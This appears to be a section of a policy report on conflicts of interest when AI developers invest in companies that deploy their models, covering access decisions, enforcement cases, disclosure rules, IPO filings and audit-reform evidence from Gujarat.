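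Developers often let a few deployers use a new model before its general release. This is useful because a small group of experienced customers can find faults before millions of people use the model. But a developer that owns a stake in a deployer has another reason to choose it for early access. If a developer part-owns one legal AI company and gives it a new model six weeks before its competitors, that company can sign up law firms while the others wait. As described earlier, OpenAI's first venture fund reportedly offered early access to win deals.

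A developer's stake in a company could also affect who gets access when computing power is scarce. The developer might protect that company's supply and cut off a competitor, then truthfully blame the shortage. The competitor would have no way to find out whether the stake had affected the choice.

In a January 2025 report, US Federal Trade Commission staff studied a similar problem in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In each, a cloud company had invested in an AI developer that also depended on it for computing power. The staff warned that such partnerships could affect other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, make it harder for the developers to switch to another cloud company, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others don't have. The staff did not measure whether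 investors treated their partners better than other customers.

A developer that invests in a deployer has some of the power over it that a cloud supplier has over a developer. It has less if the deployer can easily switch models. Harvey, for example, uses several models, so losing early access to one would hurt it less than losing a cloud supplier would hurt a developer.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

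The clearest public example of ownership affecting access is Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool that offers a choice of AI models. In June 2025, after reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut almost all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude 3 models with less than a week's notice. Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity and that the decision would harm others in the industry too. It had to stop offering those models directly to free and trial users, although people with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

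Anthropic was open about its main reason. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic wanted to concentrate on lasting partnerships. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that neither company had confirmed the purchase at that point. Anthropic was therefore reacting to a possible future owner of Windsurf.

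OpenAI's bid then failed. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and paid to license its technology, an arrangement that *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* compares to the Character.AI deal. In July, the start-up Cognition agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf. Cognition announced that Windsurf would again have full access to the latest Claude models (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Windsurf's expected owner changed in those few weeks, while its product can't have changed much. This is unusually good evidence that a developer considers ownership when it decides whom to supply. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the decision well on its own, because when Anthropic launched Claude 4, the coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot all seemed to get direct access while Windsurf did not, according to The American Bazaar.

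Cursor is an especially useful comparison because OpenAI's Startup Fund had invested in it. Anthropic apparently kept supplying Cursor but cut off a company that OpenAI was about to own outright. Control may therefore matter much more than a minority stake. A single comparison can't establish this, though, because Cursor might also have been too valuable a customer to lose.

Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf shows that commercial interests, rather than safety concerns, can decide access to a model. Anthropic had no reported stake in Windsurf, but the case makes it more plausible that a developer's shares in a deployer could also decide access. Competition between developers is a strong enough motive on its own, though. In January 2026, Anthropic also blocked software developers at Elon Musk's xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*,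 AI developers commonly refuse to let one another use their models.

### Enforcing the rules

Deployers have to accept a developer's usage rules, which typically forbid uses such as helping criminals or producing sexual content involving children. If a deployer breaks the rules, the developer can send a warning, demand changes, restrict some features, suspend access or end the contract. Outsiders usually hear only about suspensions and terminations. A developer could therefore give a company it has invested in only a private warning for something that would get another customer suspended, without outsiders knowing.

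Suspending a portfolio company can cost the developer much more in share value than in fees. In the earlier example, a $100 million start-up spends $1 million a year on the developer's models, and half of that is profit for the developer. A month's suspension would cost the developer about $42,000 in lost profit. If the suspension also cut the start-up's value by a quarter, a 2% stake would lose $500,000, which is about twelve times as much but still a small sum for a large developer.

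An owner can also influence a company without suspending it. An investor with a board seat can insist that the company fix a problem quickly, and a developer that controls a deployer can order the change. This may be better for users than a suspension, especially if they depend on the product. When Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, lawyers for the families suing it worried about how a sudden loss of access would affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on the chatbots. A developer that rarely suspends its portfolio companies may therefore be protecting its investments or solving the problems another way.

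OpenAI has enforced its policies against a company in which it has no reported stake, the Singapore toymaker FoloToy. In November 2025, researchers at the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested FoloToy's talking teddy bear, Kumma. The bear explained sexual fetishes to a user who was supposed to be a child when it ran on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. When it ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it gave tips on where to find knives, pills and matches. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and promised a safety audit of all its products.

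After an audit of about a week, FoloToy put the bear back on sale, and its web portal offered buyers OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 models, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*. Neither company replied when asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access. This was still unclear in 2026, when PIRG published another report on AI toys. Futurism noted that FoloToy might have regained access or might be using one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, and that OpenAI would not clarify which.

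FoloToy's experience suggests that OpenAI can act quickly after bad publicity, and that a suspended company may be able to return quickly too. FoloToy apparently regained access after an audit of about a week, possibly without OpenAI holding a stake in it. If a portfolio company had returned that quickly, many people would have blamed the stake. FoloToy may have earned its quick return by fixing the problem, but outsiders can't judge whether the decision was careful or lax without knowing what OpenAI checked.

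Enforcement is also patchy in general. Google forbids developers from using its AI in products for children, but PIRG found at least five toys online that were described as running on Google's Gemini models. Some of those descriptions may be false, and nobody has reported that Google owns part of the toymakers. A portfolio company that escapes punishment might be one of many deployers that the developer never checked. To find favouritism, researchers would have to compare how a developer treats its portfolio companies with how it treats other deployers.

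### Comparing portfolio companies with other deployers

Researchers could measure favouritism in early access by recording when each deployer first gets a new model. A company's head start is the number of days between that date and the general release. Portfolio companies might get longer head starts simply because they are promising businesses, so the comparison should use the change after the developer invests:

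Extra head start = (head start after investment − head start before) at portfolio companies − the same change at similar deployers

If portfolio companies' average head start rose by 25 days, from 5 to 30, while similar deployers' rose by 7 days, from 5 to 12, over the same period, the extra head start would be 18 days. To count as similar, deployers should do the same kind of work as the portfolio companies, have asked for early access and, most importantly, spend about as much on the developer's models.

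Looking separately at the portfolio companies' direct competitors would also help. If those competitors got a head start of only 4 days, compared with 12 for deployers in other markets, the developer might be holding them back as well as helping its own portfolio companies. Researchers would need to check that those competitors didn't also compete with the developer's own products, as Windsurf did with Anthropic's Claude Code.

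The developer's records would provide the best data, including the names of companies that asked for early access and didn't get it. Outsiders could make a rougher estimate from launch announcements, which often name early customers, and from the lists of models that products offer, but they would miss most refusals.

Enforcement is harder to compare, because a developer may find fewer violations at its portfolio companies if it doesn't look for them. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing the products themselves, as PIRG did. They would make the same forbidden requests to products from portfolio companies and from similar deployers that the developer hasn't funded, then send the developer a complaint about each violation, using the same format for all of them. Independent reviewers would rate how serious each violation was without seeing the company's name.

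For each complaint, the researchers would record both the penalty and when the product stopped breaking the rule, because an owner may be able to fix a problem without a suspension.

| Penalties at portfolio companies | Violations end sooner than elsewhere | Violations last longer than elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer suspensions | The developer may be using its influence as an owner to get problems fixed | The developer is probably being lenient |
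| As many suspensions, or more | The developer may be stricter with companies it partly owns | The suspensions may be too short, or the companies may be slow to fix problems |

If a developer suspended 40% of ordinary deployers that committed serious violations and 20% of portfolio companies that did, researchers would need about 80 cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so they would probably have to combine data from several developers and several years.

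The result could also depend on whether researchers complain publicly or privately. OpenAI suspended FoloToy after PIRG's findings had become public, when it was too late to keep the problem quiet. A developer has more to gain from being lenient while a complaint is private, so a stake is most likely to affect its decision then. The researchers could therefore complain privately first and publish after a fixed period, such as two weeks, unless a product is so dangerous that users need an immediate warning.

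## Disclosure rules and what disclosure achieves

Researchers need to know which deployers a developer partly owns to compare how it treats them with how it treats other deployers, but developers don't have to publish a list. Many medical researchers have had to declare their financial interests since the 1990s, so there is some experience of how to write disclosure rules and whether declarations reduce bias.

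### The medical rules

A company that asks the FDA to approve a drug or device must declare the financial interests of the outside researchers who tested it. The rule, 21 CFR Part 54, covers any stake in the company that has no public price, and publicly traded shares in it worth more than $50,000. It also covers pay that depends on the study's result, rights in the product such as patents, and other payments of more than $25,000 beyond the cost of the study. Interests held by the researcher's spouse and dependent children count too.

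The company also has to describe what it did to limit bias. The declaration goes to the FDA, which can inspect the data, ask for another study or disregard the results, but might not review the declaration at all. In 2009, the inspector general of the US health department reported that 42% of the approved applications it examined lacked some of the required financial information. For 31% of the applications, the FDA had no record of reviewing any of this information.

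Researchers with grants from the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, follow a stricter rule, 42 CFR Part 50 Subpart F. They must tell their university about any ownership interest in a private company that relates to their work. They must also declare an interest in a listed company if their shares and the past year's payments total more than $5,000. The university decides whether the interest could significantly affect the research. If so, it must manage the conflict, report it to the funding agency, and either publish the details or provide them within five business days to anyone who asks.

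Drug and device makers, rather than doctors, must report to Open Payments, a public database that the US government launched in 2014. They report payments to doctors above a low threshold, originally $10 for a single payment or $100 in total over a year, and any stakes that doctors and their close relatives hold in the companies, except publicly traded shares.

Many medical journals use a form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, on which authors list their grants, fees, shares and other ties from the past three years. The form covers ties of any value, but authors usually don't have to give amounts.

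### What the holder of a SAFE would declare

Suppose an outside tester evaluates an AI product, personally holds a SAFE in the start-up that makes it, and has no other tie to the start-up. The table shows what the two federal research rules would require in this case if they applied to AI tests.

| Tester's interest | FDA rule | Public Health Service rule |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE bought for $3,000, start-up still private | Declare | Declare |
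| $3,000 of shares, start-up now listed | Nothing to declare | Nothing to declare |
| $40,000 of shares, start-up now listed | Nothing to declare | Declare |
| $60,000 of shares, start-up now listed | Declare | Declare |

The FDA rule covers any financial interest without a readily available price, which includes a SAFE even though it is not yet a share. The Public Health Service rule covers any "ownership interest" in a private company, and a cautious university would treat a SAFE as one.

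The rules are stricter about private companies because nobody can look up what a private holding is worth. Even the parties to a deal can disagree about the value. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its Anthropic loan notes at $146.2 billion on 30 September, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. If the rules set a dollar threshold for private holdings, people could avoid declaring them by choosing a low estimate.

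Open Payments would require more detail about a doctor's SAFE in a private device maker, including the amount invested and the terms. A similar entry for OpenAI's offer to Y Combinator start-ups would show that OpenAI had paid $2 million in tokens for shares to be issued at the next priced round, and whether it would get a discount. The entry couldn't include OpenAI's percentage stake until that round took place.

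But neither research rule would cover OpenAI's own SAFE, because both apply only to individual researchers and their families. A tester would have to declare a $3,000 interest in a start-up, but the tester's employer would not have to declare a $2 million interest in the same company. Medicine has this gap too. The Public Health Service rule would cover James Wilson's shares in Genovo but not the University of Pennsylvania's. The gap is more serious for AI, because the developer itself usually holds the stake.

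### Related parties in securities law

US securities law covers companies' own dealings, but its purpose is to protect investors. Under Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a listed company must describe any transaction of more than $120,000 in which a related person has a material interest. Related persons are directors, executives, owners of more than 5% of any class of the company's voting shares, and close relatives of any of these.

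A start-up doesn't become a related person just because the company has invested in it. If OpenAI were listed, it would have to report its sales to Harvey under this rule only if a related person, such as an OpenAI executive, had a material interest in them. If the executive's only interest was a 9% holding in Harvey, OpenAI would normally not have to report the sales, because the rule disregards holdings below 10%.

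Accounting rules require a company to disclose material dealings with related parties, including any company over which it has significant influence. It is normally presumed to have that influence if it owns between 20% and 50% of the other company's voting shares. A smaller holding can count if there is other evidence of influence, such as a board seat, shared managers or dependence on the owner's technology. Anthropic's stake in Ode might qualify, since it may be about 20% and Anthropic's engineers work inside Ode's team. A 2% stake in a start-up that could easily switch models almost certainly would not qualify.

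OpenAI controls the OpenAI Deployment Company, so it will probably have to combine the two companies' accounts. Sales between them would then cancel out. An investor would learn that OpenAI owns the company but might not learn how much business the two do with each other.

### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic completed its initial public offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The offering documents describe its finances in much more detail than anything it had published before. Most of the business ties analysts have found in them are with suppliers and investors rather than customers Anthropic has invested in.

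Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it, and buy its models for their own use or products, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). They are deployers, but in this case the deployers own part of the developer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%. If Amazon found a serious fault in Claude, disclosing it could lower the value of Amazon's own investment.

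Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry no general vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, "strategic business partners" own most of the shares in this class. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Anthropic's largest relationships fall outside the sections meant to show related parties, because the definition of a related person depends on voting shares. The filing describes these relationships elsewhere, but an investor who checked only those sections would miss them.

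Cape Fear Advisors also compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts, and counted 18 relationships. Both companies named each other in only four of these. Only Anthropic named the other company in eight, only the other company named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. Suppliers usually named Anthropic if its contract was large compared with their own revenue. Four suppliers whose Anthropic contracts were worth at least 39% of their revenue all named it, whereas Google's parent Alphabet (4.1%) and Microsoft (2.1%) did not. Amazon was an exception and named Anthropic, although the contract was worth only 1.5% of its revenue.

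This pattern suggests that securities filings will reveal few stakes in deployers. Anthropic invested about $300 million in Ode, which is around 0.03% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. A stake in a typical start-up would be a far smaller share, even if the start-up's software wrote notes for thousands of doctors. But the comparison didn't include deployers, so it can't show how much Anthropic disclosed about Ode or any other customer it has invested in.

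Companies can also black out parts of the contracts they file. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes large redactions in Anthropic's commercial agreements, including chip prices and the revenue targets Anthropic must meet to get some of Google's money. The law allows companies to redact information that is confidential and not material to investors. A promise of early access to a new model might well fit that description, though it would matter a lot to the deployer's competitors.

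OpenAI's investments may stay private for longer. It submitted paperwork for its initial public offering to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) confidentially, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). In late October, Parekh wrote that the offering was expected the following year. OpenAI must publish its filing at least 15 days before presenting the shares to investors, so the public may not see it until 2027.

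### AI laws and system cards

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report covers topics such as the model's intended uses, the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It doesn't have to include the developer's investments. New York asks developers who owns them, but doesn't routinely ask which companies they own.

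The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it document how they built and distribute each model, and those with the most capable models also send the AI Office a safety report. The code doesn't require developers to disclose their stakes in companies that use their models.

Many developers also publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. System cards have no standard form, and no rule requires them to list the developer's investments. A developer could easily add a sentence about these. If it reports how well its model handles legal questions, for example, it could say that it holds shares in a legal AI company.

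### RAND's declaration

Some researchers already declare much more about their interests. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published in July by the research institute RAND and several partners, lists priorities for protecting AI systems against theft, attack and misuse. It has a detailed declaration near the start. Three of the 12 authors work for Irregular, which AI developers and governments hire to test security. A fourth, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents.

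The declaration lists the recommendations that could bring each company more business. For Irregular, these include detailed standards for simulated attacks on AI systems and protocols for auditing AI companies. Three Irregular researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop used to produce the rankings. Two of them, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, founded the company and own shares in it.

Readers can use this information to check the results. The declaration links five of the paper's ten top-ranked priorities to Irregular's or Watertight AI's business. These business interests may have influenced the ranking, but people also tend to start companies to solve problems that they and other experts consider important. More than 20 leaders from companies, government and elsewhere contributed to the ranking, which makes it harder for a few authors to control it.

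RAND gave the paper's reviewers the declaration before they began, and asked them whether the methods could systematically favour the authors with conflicts and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers had to declare their own ties and had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect.

The declaration still omits how large the founders' holdings are and which developers pay Irregular. It also covers only four authors, leaving out Nicole Nichols, who works for Palo Alto Networks, a large security company that could benefit from more spending on AI security.

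A developer could publish a similar statement when it tests a portfolio company's product. The most useful facts would be the size of the stake, when the developer acquired it, and whether the people who chose the tests report to anyone who manages the investment.

### The inquiries into Sam Altman's holdings

In 2026, American politicians also began asking about the personal investments of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 8 May, the US House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman, whose company started as a non-profit, that it was investigating whether companies use money from non-profit organisations to inflate the value of start-ups.

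The letter relies heavily on press reports about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman invested $375 million in 2021. Altman reportedly proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its previous one. OpenAI would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion, but the price would also have set the paper value of Altman's shares. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal discussion of the deal for fear that their messages might end up in court. The letter also mentions that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, holds a share of Altman's family fund and stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed.

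The committee asked for a briefing from one of OpenAI's senior lawyers or another responsible officer. It also asked for documents on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and on the audit committee that its board reportedly set up to review such conflicts after Altman's brief dismissal in 2023. The deadline was 22 May.

On 12 May, Montana's attorney general and nine others asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company goes public, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They argued that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares, because many invest through funds that hold a wide range of large companies. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

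OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, called Altman "transparent" in court and said that Altman had withdrawn from discussions about Helion, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. Withdrawing prevents an executive from voting on a deal or arguing for it in the meeting, but colleagues may still know what the chief executive wants.

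These inquiries concern a different problem from stakes in deployers. Helion is an energy company and a possible supplier to OpenAI, but it doesn't sell a product built on OpenAI's models, and nobody has alleged that Altman's shares in it affected a safety test. Securities law is also better suited to this kind of conflict. If OpenAI were listed, it would probably have to report buying $500 million of shares in a company partly owned by its chief executive as a related-party transaction, but probably wouldn't have to do so for a small stake in a medical start-up in which no executive had an interest.

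### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual argument for disclosure is that people who know about a conflict can allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in a 2005 paper, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins they had seen briefly from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of the volunteers advised by the second group knew how their adviser was paid.

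| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guess | About $16 | About $14 |
| High guess, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| High guess, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Guessers trusted the advice less when they knew about the conflict, and guessed about $6 below the suggestion instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so the guesses were slightly higher than without disclosure. As a result, the guessers earned less and the advisers earned more.

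Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the other person to discount their advice. They may also have felt less guilty about biased advice once the other person had been warned. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, a 2011 follow-up by the same researchers, had people estimate house prices and again found that disclosure could make advice more biased.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people trusted advisers less after a disclosure but could feel more obliged to follow their advice, partly because refusing would seem like accusing the adviser of bias. This pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A hospital that learned of a developer's stake in a vendor from a public register might therefore find it easier to ask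 difficult questions than one that heard about it from a friendly salesperson.

Other experiments found better results when people could respond to the disclosure. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish their advisers. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, as developers can when they decide whether to finance a deployer. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it.

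These experiments involved small sums and mostly strangers who would never meet again. A developer would probably be more cautious about exaggerating, because it has a reputation to protect and an outsider might later repeat its tests. But its customers would have the same difficulty as the people guessing the value of the coins. If a developer discloses its stake in a portfolio company and reports a 2% failure rate for that company's product, a law firm still can't tell whether the true rate is 2%, 3% or 6%.

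Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in funder and quality. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded its trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. They discounted company-funded trials even when the trials were well designed. Disclosure could similarly lead customers to distrust a developer's careful tests as much as its careless ones, which would give the developer less reason to test carefully.

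Experts may not adjust for disclosed conflicts at all. In a trial at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) showed authors' conflict-of-interest declarations to some reviewers but not others. The two groups gave very similar ratings across almost 1,500 papers. RAND's declaration, however, cites research showing that reviewers examine a paper more closely when they know about its authors' conflicts. RAND also asked its reviewers specific questions about bias, which may work better than disclosure alone.

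### After doctors' payments became public

Even if readers ignore a disclosure, it could reduce bias by making people embarrassed to take the money. This effect is easier to study in earlier state laws than in Open Payments, which began in every US state at once and so left no unaffected states for comparison.

Pham-Kanter, Alexander and Nair (2012) found that disclosure laws in Maine and West Virginia had little or no effect on whether doctors prescribed branded or generic drugs. By contrast, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, found that prescriptions fell in all three classes of drug studied in Massachusetts, whose law took effect in 2009. They compared doctors near the state's borders with doctors on the other side. But Massachusetts also restricted gifts to doctors at about the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

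Payments to American doctors remain common. Sayed and colleagues (2024) counted about $12 billion in payments between 2013 and 2022, with 57% of eligible doctors receiving at least one. Mitchell and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies. In 30 of them, every analysis found that doctors who received money prescribed more of the drugs concerned or spent more on them. The other six had mixed results. Companies may partly be choosing doctors who already like their drugs, so these studies don't show how much of the prescribing the money caused. They do suggest that publishing the payments didn't end the link between payments and prescribing.

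Few patients seem to use the information in Open Payments. In a survey from 2014, the year the database opened, Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that 65% of people had recently seen a doctor who had received a payment from industry, but only 5% knew whether their own doctor had. Kanter and colleagues (2019) later found that the database had not significantly increased this knowledge. Hospitals and law firms would be more likely to check a register of developers' stakes in the companies that deploy their models, because they buy AI products less often than patients visit doctors and usually have lawyers to review the contract.

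Researchers have used Open Payments much more than patients have, because it gives the date, amount and recipient of each payment. A register with the date and size of each stake would similarly let researchers compare how a developer treated a company before and after investing in it, though they would still need the test results and incident reports.

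## Separating the investor from the assessor

After a conflict is disclosed, the same people still make the judgement, and customers often can't correct for any bias. Stronger remedies change who makes the judgement or who profits from it. Most of them either cost the developer money or deprive it of useful knowledge about the deployer.

### Keeping investors out of the decision

The least burdensome remedy is recusal, in which a person with an interest leaves a decision to others. Suppose someone complains that Harvey has broken OpenAI's usage rules. Neither the partner who runs OpenAI's first venture fund nor any executive who owned Harvey shares would take part in deciding whether to suspend Harvey. Recusal works best for deployment decisions and incident reports, which usually involve a few identifiable decisions. A safety evaluation involves hundreds of small choices, and it is hard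 to keep a manager with an interest away from all of them. The main drawback of recusal is losing the advice of the people who know the deployer best.

Recusal can't remove the conflict when the developer itself owns the stake. OpenAI is the majority owner of the OpenAI Deployment Company, so if one OpenAI employee stepped aside from a decision, any colleague who took over would also have a link to the investment.

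A developer can also separate its investment arm from its safety staff. Investment managers would have no say over testers' budgets, pay or promotion, and couldn't discuss tests of a portfolio company with the testers. This mainly protects safety evaluations. The arrangement resembles the separate affiliates that some American banks set up before 1933.

Investment banks offer some evidence on how well such walls work. In the early 2000s, US regulators made large banks separate their analysts' pay and supervision from the business of winning clients. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan et al., 2009) found that analysts at a company's own bank were afterwards no more likely than other analysts to recommend the company's shares. However, they were still reluctant to make negative recommendations, and recommendations in general became less informative. A wall at an AI developer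 might similarly stop testers from overpraising a portfolio company's product but leave them reluctant to call it unsafe.

A wall between investment staff and testers can also block information that the testers need. If an investment manager hears at a board meeting that Harvey's product has started inventing court cases, the testers should know that day. A one-way rule would solve much of this problem. Investment staff would have to pass on any faults they heard about, but would learn nothing about test results before publication. The rule would be hard to apply at Ode, where Anthropic's engineers work inside the team. The developer's chief executive would still be in charge of both investment staff and testers.

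### Giving up votes or shares

A developer can keep its shares in a deployer but give up its votes and any board seat. The deployer would then be freer to publicise a fault in the developer's model or switch to a competitor's. This protects the deployer's judgements more than the developer's, because the developer still loses money when the deployer's value falls.

The cost to safety is that the developer can no longer order a repair, and may not see complaints until the public does.

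Selling the stake removes the developer's interest as an owner from all three judgements, although its interest in fees remains. The sale may be expensive because private companies' shares are hard to sell. If the owner of 1% of Harvey sold at 20% below the latest valuation, it would give up about $31 million. A SAFE that has not yet converted into shares may have no buyer. OpenAI could hardly sell the OpenAI Deployment Company without abandoning its reason for creating it.

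Before selling its shares in a deployer, a developer also has an incentive to keep any bad news quiet until it has the money. An independent trustee could choose the date, which would make it harder to time the sale around a safety finding. It would be simpler for the developer not to buy shares at all, and to offer promising deployers early access and credits instead.

### The Gujarat experiment

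A developer could also leave the assessment to an outsider with no stake in the product. This mainly protects safety evaluations. It costs money, and the outsider has to learn what the developer already knows about the model and the product. If the developer or deployer chooses and pays the outsider, a new conflict replaces the old one. Williams and Scurrell warn that evaluators who depend financially on the companies they assess recreate the problem they are supposed to solve.

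Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a solution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

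The researchers took 473 plants and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, typically within two weeks.
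- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
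| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings that auditors reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported illegal levels of particulates (soot and dust) at only 7% of plants, while the re-checks found them at 59%. Many of the auditors' reports were just under the limit, which suggests that they were often making up readings that were legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of legal readings by about 80%.

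Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from attracting more honest firms. The old system's licensing rules and limits on repeat audits were clearly not enough. Williams and Scurrell propose similar measures for AI, accrediting evaluators and rotating them, and these may not be enough either.

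Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction came from less water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so other plants had less reason to cut pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the average difference.

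Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change helped. Over a longer period, the colleges might start colluding with the auditors. The experiment is good evidence on how to keep an outside assessor honest, but it doesn't measure the effect of owning shares, because the auditors' conflict came from fees.

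### Copying the experiment for AI products

The re-checks would be the easiest part to copy, because a second tester could put new questions to the same version of a product within days. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls on that day. A deployer could give a known tester a better model than its customers get. Testers should therefore buy the product through an ordinary account, though this may break the deployer's terms of use. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours, or legal protection, for outside evaluators who test in good faith.

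Paying testers for accuracy would be harder, because serious failures are often rare. Suppose a product fails 2% of the time, and the tester and the re-checker each ask it 1,000 questions. Chance alone would make their results differ by more than one percentage point about one time in ten. The average difference over 20 products would be much more reliable, with a standard error of about 0.14 points, so it would be fairer to base a tester's pay on many re-checks.

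A central pool would need a source of money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests several, including insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best. As a hypothetical example, a levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of annual AI sales would raise $50 million. If each product test or re-check cost $50,000, that would pay for 800 tests and re-checks of 20% of them, with $2 million left for administration.

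Random assignment depends on having enough qualified testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most capable models. Some of them will have ties to a given developer, and an expert on cyberattacks may be a poor judge of medical notes. The draw would have to be limited to testers with the right expertise and no stake in the developer, the deployer or their competitors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to understand a client, as they probably would with complicated AI products.

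Checking reports in Gujarat made false ones rarer, but pollution fell because the regulator was willing to punish plants. Similarly, a regulator, an insurer or large customers would need to act on the results of honest tests of AI products.

The same approach could also protect incident reporting. An inspector could take a random sample of a deployer's complaints and check whether the serious ones had reached the developer and the authorities. The approach would be much less useful for deployment decisions. A second visit can confirm a pollution reading, but there is often no agreed answer to whether a developer should have delayed a model or suspended a customer. An outsider could only review the records and judge whether the developer had treated similar companies alike.

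### Rules for auditors and notified bodies

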